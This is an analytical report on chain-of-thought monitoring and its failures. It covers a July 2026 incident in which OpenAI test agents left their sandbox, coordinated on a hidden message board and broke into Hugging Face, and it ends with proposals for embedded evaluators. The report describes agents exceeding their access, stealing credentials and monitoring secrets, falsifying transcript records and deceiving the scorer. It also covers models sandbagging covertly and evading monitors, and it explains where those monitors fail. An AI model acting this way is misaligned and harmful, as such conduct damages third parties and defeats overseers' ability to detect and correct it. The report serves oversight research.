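Outsiders often see only a summary of a model's chain of thought. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, warn that summaries can remove hesitation and self-correction and make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to verify how models are used, reports that OpenAI gives customers summaries of its models' reasoning and withholds the original text. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, found that up to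 80% of the summaries were missing during long simulated cyber tasks with Astra.

### Testing whether the reasoning is faithful

A chain of thought is *faithful* if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes early tests in which researchers cut a model's reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it, or paraphrased it. If inserting a serious mistake does not change the answer, the model probably did not depend on that part of the text.

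In 2025, researchers at Anthropic added hints to questions and looked for cases in which a hint changed the model's answer. In many of those cases, the model's stated reasoning did not mention the hint. A supervisor reading that reasoning would see a plausible argument for the answer and no sign that the hint had changed it.

Similar problems occur on ordinary questions, without artificially planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for contradictions in models' answers to such questions. Suppose a model answers yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, and yes again when the question is reversed. If it supports each answer with a different argument, at least one argument is unlikely to be the real reason for its answer. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful than others, but not completely faithful.

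### Measuring what a monitor can detect

OpenAI measures *monitorability* rather than faithfulness. Monitorability is whether a monitor can predict some property of a model's behaviour from what the monitor reads. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a model that does a long multiplication without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4. The model's reasoning is not fully faithful, but a monitor that knows the fact can still follow it. Monitoring fails if the relevant information is missing or the monitor cannot understand it.

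The tests are of three kinds:

- Intervention tests change something in the task, for example by adding a hint, and ask the monitor whether the change influenced the answer.
- Process tests use problems with few possible solutions and ask which steps the model took.
- Outcome-property tests ask about a feature of the result, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task.

The score, g-mean², is the share of cases of misbehaviour that the monitor catches multiplied by the share of cases without it that the monitor clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72, and one that flags everything scores 0. A monitor whose alarms are unrelated to the misbehaviour scores *a*(1 − *a*), where *a* is the share of all cases it flags, and this is never more than 0.25.

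A supervisor's workload depends on how rare misbehaviour is, but the score does not. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of tasks that involve misbehaviour and clears 99% of the rest, for a score of 0.89. If 1 task in 1,000 involves misbehaviour, the monitor raises 90 correct alarms and 999 false ones in 100,000 tasks.

Chance can also distort the intervention tests. OpenAI runs each question 30 times with the hint and 30 times without it. If the hints had no effect, about half the questions would still seem to show one, and the monitor's score would drop for missing an influence that did not exist. Guan and colleagues therefore use 18 runs from each group to decide whether the effect is large enough, and calculate the score from the other 12. If the model gives the hinted answer in 4 of the 18 runs without the hint, it must give that answer in at least 10 of the 18 runs with the hint. An apparent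 fall in monitorability during one training run turned out to be noise of this kind.

Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, use a language model to score whether a person could follow a model's reasoning and whether that reasoning contains everything a person would need to reach the same answer. The method works on existing text, without planted hints or misbehaviour. They present it as a supplement to tests with models that deliberately evade monitoring.

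A monitor can fail even when it has all the relevant information. Li and colleagues asked three OpenAI models to judge another model's analyses of possible security flaws, and gave them the code, the reasoning, the answer and a reference answer. The judges' majority verdict was right 42% of the time, whereas calling every analysis correct would have been right 53% of the time. Across analyses by three different models, the judges identified only 4 of the 34 incorrect ones. In one case, all the judges accepted a claim that a certain character would cause a memory overflow, although the functions involved all stop at that character.

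Two people judging the same material agreed moderately well (κ = 0.56, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The AI judges agreed with either person much less (κ ≈ 0.15). The main test had only 59 cases, and judges from one company may share errors, so a different monitor might do better.

### Why written reasoning can be useful evidence

The main argument for monitoring chain of thought is that models may need to write out their reasoning to do hard tasks. If a model cannot solve a problem without writing down intermediate steps, it cannot carry out a plan of similar difficulty without leaving text for a monitor to read. Written reasoning has also exposed misbehaviour in practice. Guan and colleagues report that OpenAI uses it to detect *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended.

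OpenAI tested the main argument by asking models to solve a mathematics problem in secret while working on a software task. It chose problems that take Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens (words or parts of words) to solve. Astra solved some of them, but a monitor with access to both its reasoning and its actions detected the extra work every time. This is good evidence that Astra cannot conceal long reasoning inside unrelated text. However, OpenAI had instructed the monitor to look for irrelevant mathematics, and a monitor in ordinary use has no advance information about what a model might be hiding.

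According to *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (Schulz, 2025), a developer would have to show, before relying on such a safety case, that the model lacks dangerous capabilities when it works without a chain of thought and that monitoring can detect any dangerous capability that a chain of thought gives it.

The first condition has become harder to meet. AISI measured how well models solve competition mathematics problems without writing any reasoning. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate reached 50% on problems that take a person 3.6 minutes, and Astra's reached 50% on problems that take 30.9 minutes. AISI cautioned that Astra's figure may be too high if similar problems were in its training data.

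### What OpenAI found when it tested Astra

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the Astra model on 3 September, states that Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI compared the two using monitors with access to different parts of the record.

| What the monitor saw | Astra's score compared with Sol's |
|---|---|
| The task and the chain of thought | Lower at most lengths of reasoning, with a smaller gap when the reasoning was long |
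| The task, the actions and the outputs | Higher |
| All of these | Lower at most lengths |

Most of the decline occurred because Astra wrote less reasoning, and sometimes none. In several tests, the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared chains of thought of the same length. The gap remained in two other tests, including one where the question contained a patient's opinion. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but Astra gave what looked like an independent justification in its reasoning, much as it did in the earlier experiments with hints.

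The higher score from actions alone is only partly encouraging. In one test, both models leaked the same confidential figures, and Astra scored better because it hid them less skilfully.

Astra can also control what it writes in its reasoning much more than Sol or the older GPT-5.5 can. OpenAI measures this by giving a model instructions about its reasoning, such as to avoid certain words. When the reasoning was between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, Astra complied 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI's earlier *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* presented the lack of this ability as reassuring. But control is only an indirect warning sign. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared 12 models and found that the relationship between control and monitorability varied with the instruction and the test.

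To test whether two models, Sol and Astra, could evade monitoring, OpenAI told them to *sandbag*, or deliberately underperform, on a test of dangerous knowledge. Both models lowered their accuracy from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told them to avoid detection, a monitor that read their chains of thought caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate mistakes but fewer than 11% of Astra's. The first stage of OpenAI's regular monitoring caught almost none from either model. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch covert sandbagging reliably.

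These results show what Astra can do when instructed, but not what it tends to do. OpenAI did see some tendency towards evasion in another test, where it told Astra to attack a planted target. Mentioning that a monitor was reading the reasoning was enough to reduce detection. A monitor that also saw the actions caught every attack.

OpenAI released Astra because its other tests suggested that Astra misbehaves less than Sol. In a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks, OpenAI's monitor flagged 34 serious cases for Astra and 73 for Sol. But the monitor judged misbehaviour by reading the chain of thought, so a model that wrote less about its misbehaviour could receive fewer flags without behaving any better. Astra also did better on tests that judged actions, which avoid this problem. When OpenAI gave the models very difficult hacking exercises with a forbidden shortcut, Sol made a substantial attempt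 at the shortcut 55.4% of the time and Astra never did. Astra therefore probably does misbehave less, but the flags alone are poor evidence of how much less.

Even reasoning that mentions the rules may not predict whether the model will follow them. In simulated cyber tests, AISI examined a set of runs likely to lead to attacks on targets outside the assignment. Astra considered the limits of its assignment in every run, but still often attacked a forbidden target. It also often considered that the environment might be simulated, so AISI could not tell whether it would do the same in a real environment.

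### Keeping automated graders away from the reasoning

Developers train reasoning models by rewarding good results, often using another language model as the grader. If the grader also reads the chain of thought and lowers the mark when the model writes that it plans to cheat, training rewards the model both for not cheating and for not writing about it. A model that learns only to stop writing about it keeps cheating, and a monitor that reads the chain of thought loses its evidence. OpenAI therefore tries to keep graders from seeing the reasoning.

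Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines OpenAI's discovery that graders had accidentally seen the chains of thought of several models during part of their training. OpenAI found no easily measured effect on the graders' marks, and the models' monitorability scores stayed fairly constant. Redwood, an AI safety research organisation, saw a draft of OpenAI's analysis. Its reviewer wrote that these results removed about 80% of the extra concern the discovery had caused him.

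The reviewer's remaining concern was that training might have suppressed rare but important statements. The affected grader graded 1.5% of the training runs of one model, GPT-5.4 Thinking. If the model had mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of those runs, and the grader had penalised it each time, training would have discouraged such statements in only 1.5 of every 100,000 runs. That is too few to change the monitorability score, but there are so many training runs that it might have been enough to stop the model from mentioning the wish. The reviewer thought this unlikely, but the published evidence could not rule it out.

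Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error at Anthropic exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward process and affected three models before anyone noticed. A smaller error had already affected one of those models.

Avoiding such errors may not be enough to preserve monitorability. OpenAI is fairly confident that no significant grading of this kind affected Astra, but the model's control over its reasoning still increased during training. The Redwood review describes two other possible causes of unreliable reasoning. Developers sometimes train new models on text from older ones, and rewarding the final answer can change how a model reasons.

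A model's design could also reduce how much it needs to write. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses a looped architecture, which passes information through the same layers repeatedly, allowing more computation before the model writes its next word. The experts quoted were less worried about Astra than about other companies extending the technique until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. OpenAI is confident that the looped architecture did not cause Astra's increased control over its reasoning. An unusual design does not always make monitoring harder. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) ran OpenAI's public tests on a model that generates text differently from most, and found it about as monitorable as its conventional counterpart.

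### Reading the model's activations

A model's activations could provide evidence when it writes little. Li and colleagues recorded activations while a model reread its own reasoning on 200 security problems. They then trained *probes*, which are small classifiers, to detect from the activations whether the reasoning included certain steps, such as identifying a flaw. Given one case with the step and one without, the probes scored the case with the step higher between 84% and 98% of the time.

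A classifier that read only the text did about as well as the probes, so the probes may have detected only what the model was reading. Li and colleagues then removed the pattern linked to identifying a flaw while the model generated its answer. This changed 15 of 59 verdicts, while removing random patterns changed between 5 and 11. The difference suggests an effect, but its statistical significance is borderline.

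*Beyond Training* describes activation monitoring as still at the research stage, but OpenAI has begun to use it, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. Classifiers read the activations, while automated investigators follow the model's reasoning and use of tools. If staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI halts the process. OpenAI thus treats missing information as a reason to stop, whereas the aircraft crew with the dark fault light carried on.

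### Records that the agent does not write

File changes, network logs and test results come closest to an independent check, because other systems produce them. If an agent reports that it changed two files and that all the tests passed, a supervisor can list the changed files and rerun the tests on another machine. This works only if the agent cannot edit the records and did not write the tests.

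OpenAI tested how well monitors could detect sabotage from records of a model's reasoning and actions. It gave Astra a real coding task and secretly instructed it to carry out sabotage as well. Monitors that saw the actions detected far more of the sabotage than those that saw only the reasoning. A sensitive monitor designed for the test and given the full record detected almost all of it. OpenAI's regular monitoring system also examined the full record but sometimes gave the sabotage too low a priority to alert the security team immediately.

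The agent's text can also mislead those reviewing the records. In one of the few cases that the specialised monitor missed, Astra had described the forbidden change as a legitimate test, and the monitor accepted that description. Carlucci and colleagues had expected human reviewers to make the same mistake. Removing the text would be a poor solution, because in OpenAI's standard tests the monitors that could read the reasoning did substantially better than those that saw only the actions. A monitor could instead judge the actions first and read the reasoning afterwards.

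Records are least helpful when a model misbehaves by doing less than it could. In the sandbagging test, the record of a 68.9% score was accurate, but it would have been the same for a weaker model doing its best. To tell the two apart, evaluators need another estimate of the model's ability, for example from similar tasks where it had no reason to hold back.

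## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face: what each party could see

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face detected the intrusion with its own security systems but did not know whose agents were responsible. OpenAI had records of the agents' commands and reasoning but did not connect them with the break-in until a week after the attack ended.

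The agents are the component in this case. Their supervisors are the OpenAI staff who ran the tests and responded to security alerts. To stop the attack, these staff had to find out that the agents had reached the internet and were using it to attack another company.

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures whether a model can exploit a given security flaw. They ran in a sandbox without direct internet access, but could install software through Artifactory, a package store on OpenAI's network. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, but the agents found ways to leave messages for each other in Artifactory and to reach the internet through it.

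### Warnings before the attack

In its technical report on the incident (2026), OpenAI traces the messages back to 12 May, when an agent in a training run left a note asking for a missing file. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through Artifactory. Around that time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed some of the forbidden internet access.

On 27 June, a security monitoring tool raised an alert about agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

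On 4 July, the agents' traffic made Artifactory unavailable. An alert the next day led responders to evidence of an intruder with administrator-level control. They took Artifactory offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt the service, which also erased the messages. OpenAI restarted its cyber tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet on 8 July.

According to OpenAI, the leaders handling the July incident did not know about the message board or realise how significant the agents' communication was. Yet an internal team had seen the board in May, and responders had identified it on 27 June. The company therefore had independent evidence of the problem that did not reach the people who needed it. Carlucci and colleagues had described a similar loss scenario for their imaginary developer, in which a warning gets lost on its way to the safety team.

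The June alert reached people who could have had the run stopped. In STPA's terms, leaving it running was an unsafe control action, because a stop command was needed and not given. OpenAI has not explained why the on-call staff thought stopping was unnecessary, and is still reviewing its response.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI largely accepts this. Its technical report says that some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, and its blog post from the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), says they "should have".

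### The attack and the search for its source

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents on the new message board between 8 and 13 July. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved ran an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol.

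The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, which are programs that process datasets. They also downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents had tampered with its public models and datasets.

| Date in July | What happened | What the companies knew |
|---|---|---|
| 8–10 | Agents regain internet access, set up a new message board and share Hugging Face users' credentials | OpenAI reports no alert |
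| 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems | Hugging Face detects the intrusion and locks them out on 13 July. OpenAI reports no alert |
| 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion | It knows that AI agents were responsible, but not which model they used |
| 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer | It wants to know whether the intrusion affected its own data |
| 19 | OpenAI's security tool raises an alert about activity in OpenAI's own systems | Responders trace this to ExploitGym but see no link to Hugging Face |
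| 20 | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | The companies compare evidence and connect the two incidents |
| 21 | OpenAI discloses its involvement | The public learns whose agents they were |

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 20 July to have the stolen credentials replaced. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the attack. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) identifies this conversation as the moment OpenAI found out it was responsible.

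Hugging Face's investigators had also found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server and an outside account that the agents used to store files. OpenAI does not report when the investigators first noticed the address. As with the faulty valve indicator and the separate switch on the valve stem, comparing the two companies' records revealed something that neither company had recognised from its own.

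OpenAI began its investigation after the security tool raised an alert about unusual activity in OpenAI's own research systems, which the agents had turned to after 13 July. The attack on Hugging Face did not trigger this alert. If the agents had stopped after that attack, OpenAI would not have received the alert and might have had to wait for Hugging Face to trace the attack.

The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. OpenAI does not report that the agents used these credentials. Even so, the theft put the tool at risk, and its value depended on the agents being unable to interfere with it.

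Another incident, involving OpenAI and an Australian Medicare portal, took longer to come to light. The access took place in June 2026. OpenAI discovered it in August and reported it to the Australian government in September. In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI made the connection nine days after the break-in began and told Hugging Face the same day.

### Which monitors were running

OpenAI had several kinds of monitoring, but the kind that could read the agents' reasoning was not running on these tests.

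| Monitor | What it covered | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's security monitoring | The research network and its services | Raised alerts on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July, which responders investigated |
| OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors | Many major training runs and most internal use of coding agents | Nothing, because they did not run on these tests |
| Filters and automatic reviewers of risky actions | OpenAI's products for customers | Nothing, because OpenAI did not apply them to these tests |
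| Hugging Face's security monitoring | Its own systems | Flagged the intrusion |

OpenAI left the filters off to measure the models' full hacking ability. That is a good reason not to block an agent's actions during a test, but it does not justify omitting a monitor that only reads the agent's reasoning. OpenAI says it had focused its chain-of-thought monitoring on internal coding rather than research.

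In this case, the agents' written reasoning would have been valuable evidence. One agent that found the message board wrote "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". Another described the attack on Hugging Face as "arguably unauthorized". OpenAI claims that the monitoring system it had in August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

The number of agents involved makes the claim plausible, but how strongly it supports the claim depends on whether a monitor's misses were independent. Within three hours of the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted there. If a monitor had a 5% chance of flagging each agent, and its misses were independent, the chance of at least one alarm would be 93%. If it flagged either all of them or none, the chance would be 5%. The agents mostly ran the same model and wrote similar things, so the monitor's misses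 would probably have been correlated.

OpenAI also made its claim after studying the incident with monitors it had improved to recognise the behaviour it had found. It published no false-alarm rate with the claim, so outsiders cannot judge how many other alerts responders would have had to handle that day.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a system in which a language model sorts security data and picks out the important signals. Several of these signals together revealed the attack, which had spread through Hugging Face's systems over a weekend. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes, any day of the week.

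### How Hugging Face reconstructed the attack

Hugging Face's technical timeline, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), reconstructs about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives daily totals, including 7,677 actions on 11 July.

The investigators recovered the actions from logs that the agents had left on an outside computing service, then matched them with records from Hugging Face's platform. This check was important because the agents had controlled the machine that held the first set of logs. The agents had also encrypted many of their instructions, most of which the investigators deciphered.

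They used language models for much of this work. Commercial models refused because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2, a model anyone can download, on its own computers. This kept the stolen credentials inside the company. It also meant the analysis did not depend on either of the models behind the attack, although different models can make the same mistakes.

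### What the outside investigators could examine

Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. The two organisations published the same report. METR took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of its models, worth about $400,000. CrowdStrike, a security company retained to assist OpenAI's lawyers, helped with OpenAI's own investigation.

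OpenAI limited the METR and Redwood investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the data came from 7 July or later. The agreed questions covered the agents' actions, reasoning and collaboration, but not the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its investigation or its planned remedies. The public therefore has to rely mainly on OpenAI's account of the ignored warnings in May and June and of the response on 19 July.

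Within those limits, the investigators had unusually good access. They examined the messages from the main board and about 1,300 agent transcripts that included the original reasoning. On the first two visits they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts, which it had selected with a simple search for agents that had used the board. They already had some of these.

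They checked this collection by taking 100 messages at random and looking for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. From this, they estimated that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Some transcripts had gaps, so the records covered a little over 90% of that activity.

The investigators could not question the internal research model, because OpenAI had shut it down, and they had no direct access to OpenAI's systems. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a day after agents had gained administrator access to the cluster that ran Artifactory. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had altered the messages, but could not rule it out. They could not explain why a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, and OpenAI's report does not explain it either.

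The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, even though Sol agents had taken part in the attack. They acknowledge that they could not have relied on catching Sol if it had deliberately deceived them. They did find errors in its analysis, including invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

Sol also tended to describe events from the agent's viewpoint. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious code change with a harmless-looking description, and Sol's summary did not make the deception clear. The investigators checked what they could by hand. Repeating part of the analysis with another company's model could have revealed some of the errors specific to Sol.

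OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report, and limited them to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. The investigators state that, apart from redactions noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also admit that not wanting to discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions, but they stand by their findings.

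### Where the accounts differ

The reports differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. In its technical report, OpenAI says they were looking for solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked, since many already had the correct answers.

The agents believed that the scorer would check their transcripts and reject an answer obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not do this, so they could have just submitted the answers. OpenAI's blog post also describes this mistaken belief, which brings its account closer to the investigators' view. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had been exploring what it could do.

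The reports differ more seriously on how reliable the transcripts are. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed to falsify the record of an agent's actions affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of their collection, in which an agent appeared to run one command but ran another. Both statements could be true if OpenAI's monitors read a different record from these transcripts, or if OpenAI meant only changes to existing entries, but the reports do not resolve this.

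The known false entries were small, obvious tests, but the investigators could not rule out other false entries that were better hidden. The agents' reasoning could be more informative than the list of commands in these transcripts, because agents had altered the list. The agents wrote openly about deceiving the scorer and did not seem to try to falsify their reasoning.

### Changes to OpenAI's monitoring

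OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol has access to tools during reinforcement learning or testing. For models in the same class as Astra, the requirement also covers all other use with tools. This closes the gap that left the ExploitGym agents unmonitored.

OpenAI is also adding sensors to individual machines, along with tripwires and automatic probes that test whether its controls work. It is building tools that can stop every test of a given type at once, and writing clearer rules on who can stop a run or approve its restart.

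OpenAI's rule is to pause an activity when staff cannot dismiss a severe alert within 30 minutes. If that rule had applied on 27 June and OpenAI had classed the network alert as severe, the responders would have had to pause the run, because they had confirmed that the activity was real.

Even this may be too slow once an attack is under way. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour, so an hour could pass before they pause anything. On 11 July, agents obtained secret data from Hugging Face's servers at 04:38 and posted the company's production credentials on the message board 26 minutes later, at 05:04. The most severe alerts page staff directly, and OpenAI is working on stopping tests automatically if nobody responds. An alert during the agents' earlier attempts to reach the internet would have given staff much more time to respond.

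Most of the evidence on whether the new monitoring works comes from OpenAI's own tests of Astra. In those tests, the regular monitoring system did worse than monitors designed for the tests.

A stronger test would include the people who respond to alarms. OpenAI could stage a harmless breach during an ordinary test, without warning the responders, and measure how long they take to stop the run. The planned automatic probes can show whether an alarm sounds, but on 27 June one did, and the responders let the run continue.

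## Outside evaluators and legally required audits of AI developers

When responders let the ExploitGym run continue on 27 June, nobody outside OpenAI could object. Outsiders mostly judge an AI developer by what it publishes about itself and by short tests of models it is about to release. In this section, the component is the whole developer, including its staff, monitors and models. Its supervisors are its board, governments, and the outside evaluators who inform them and the public.

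In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, promised to bring in *embedded evaluators*, outside assessors who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI soon made the same promise. By late November both companies had agreed to let evaluators in, but on very different terms.

### What tests before release miss

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Most of the agents involved ran a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, so a test before release would not have covered them. Apollo adds that many risks depend on the controls around a model, such as whether monitors cover every place it runs. A test of the model alone cannot reveal gaps in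 those controls.

Tests before release are also rushed. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' knowledge of biology, five business days with GPT-6 Astra. SecureBio got four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends that developers start with three subjects: the monitoring of internal agents, the security controls and permissions that limit those agents, and whether the models behave as their developers intend (alignment). It also calls for continuous assessments, with a detailed public report at least every quarter and a clear procedure for raising urgent problems.

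An open letter of 18 September, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), lists five conditions for a credible assessment:

- The developer does not own or govern the evaluator, has no other significant business with it, and does not make payment depend on the findings. The evaluator keeps editorial control.
- Several organisations with different expertise take part, and they can say where they disagree.
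- Evaluators publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and can speak to the developer's board without a filter. The developer may remove only certain kinds of sensitive information, within a time limit.
- The developer cannot retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and their funding does not depend on its goodwill.
- Evaluators get the same access as the senior employees who do comparable work, including private conversations with staff.

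More than 100 people signed in a personal capacity, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Some signatories work for organisations that would do the evaluating, such as METR and Transluce, so they have both expertise and an interest in the terms.

### Claims that evidence can disprove

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to confirm or disprove specific safety claims made by the developer. A day later, Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) applied this to *subversion*, a model's attempts to undermine the mechanisms that keep it or its successors under control. Apollo thinks a developer must be able to make four claims:

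1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Strong tests, including deliberate attempts to provoke it, find no tendency towards subversion.
3. The model never attempted subversion while the developer was using it internally.
4. Monitors would detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

One confirmed attempt would disprove the third claim. The second is harder to settle because a model that behaves well in every test may not have met the situation that would make it misbehave. Apollo Research wants outsiders to check the first by examining intermediate versions of the model, the tasks and rewards used in training, and how the developer responded to warning signs.

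According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), METR's October proposal explains how to find the worst things a developer's agents might plausibly do. Evaluators would ideally have access to the code and computing systems that an employee studying the same questions would use.

METR has also proposed a method for investigating serious incidents, which The Decoder describes in *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Investigators would first establish which models took part and under what conditions, which safeguards were active, and how the agents' reasoning developed. They would then look for causes in the models' training. They would need to run the models again, partly to find out whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

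Specific claims are easier to check than the general question of whether a developer is safe, but checking them can miss problems that no claim covers. Apollo's four claims concern what the model does and whether anyone would detect it. An evaluator could confirm that OpenAI's monitoring tool worked on 27 June without examining the decision to let the run continue. A broad search is more likely to find such a problem, but it is harder to know when the search is finished.

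### Checking whether monitors cover every agent

On 19 November, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, extended Apollo's approach to the AI monitors that watch a developer's internal agents. They propose six claims, beginning with these three:

- Coverage: monitors run wherever the developer uses agents internally.
- Capability: the monitors would detect a *rogue internal deployment*, in which agents run inside the company in ways it did not intend.
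- Trust: the developer can trust the monitors themselves.

The coverage claim is the easiest to disprove, because finding one unmonitored setting is enough. It would have been false for OpenAI in July, when the company's chain-of-thought monitors were not running on the ExploitGym tests.

An evaluator who asks only for the monitoring system's records will not find unmonitored agents, because those agents leave no entries in them. The evaluator also needs a list of agents from a source independent of the monitors, such as records of which jobs used the company's computers. Any agent that appears in the computing records but not in the monitoring records is a counterexample to the claim that all agents are monitored.

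Random sampling is better for checking monitoring coverage overall than for checking it in small groups of sessions. If an evaluator draws 300 agent sessions at random from the computing records and finds that all of them were monitored, the evaluator can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all sessions are unmonitored. But an unusual kind of test that accounts for 1 session in 1,000 would be missing from such a sample about 74% of the time. The evaluator therefore also has to list the settings in which agents run and check each one. One way is to start a harmless agent in each setting, have it do something the monitor should flag, and see whether an alert arrives.

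This requires access to the computing records and the monitors' settings and code, as well as permission to run agents. Conversations with staff also matter, because a researcher may know of a temporary experiment that isn't on any list.

METR and Redwood Research did some independent verification at OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August, when they examined its internal system for monitoring AI agents. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* reports their estimate that between 75% and 94% of the internal traffic from agents at least as capable as GPT-5.5 was eligible for monitoring. They also found weaknesses that agents could in principle have used to avoid monitoring. OpenAI was already expanding the system during the exercise. It says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR has not checked the fixes.

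Suppose a monitor catches 90% of the misbehaviour in the traffic it reads, and misbehaviour is equally common in the traffic it doesn't read. If it reads 75% of the traffic, it catches 67.5% of all misbehaviour. Improving the monitor until it catches 99% of the misbehaviour in what it reads would raise this to about 74%, while extending the original monitor to all traffic would raise it to 90%. If agents misbehave more when they know no monitor is reading their work, coverage matters even more.

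Even with full coverage, an evaluator would still need to check the claim about trust. monika_j and Hobbhahn point out that developers often build monitors from their own models, and in the experiments on language models as judges, related models tended to make the same mistakes. An evaluator could plant known misbehaviour and compare how well it is detected by the developer's monitor and by one built on another company's model.

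### What Anthropic and OpenAI have allowed

METR had done some of this work before the September promises. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the original chains of thought, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The Decoder reports that METR documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

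Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator in mid-September. In October it gave METR employee-level access. Elbadil's *أنثروبيك تمنح باحثي METR صلاحيات موظفين لتقييم نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي*, an Arabic news report, says that METR's researchers received laptops, office space and the tools staff use every day, and that Anthropic encouraged employees to be as open with them as with colleagues. Anthropic sorts its evaluators into three tiers, and only METR is in the top one. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need permission to publish.

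OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the terms at length. Apollo will send six people for four months to test its four claims about subversion. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and can set its own priorities within it. Transluce will spend six weeks examining whether OpenAI's alignment tests are good enough, with a longer study planned for early 2027. Goodfire, which specialises in interpreting models' internals, will mainly report to OpenAI's own researchers.

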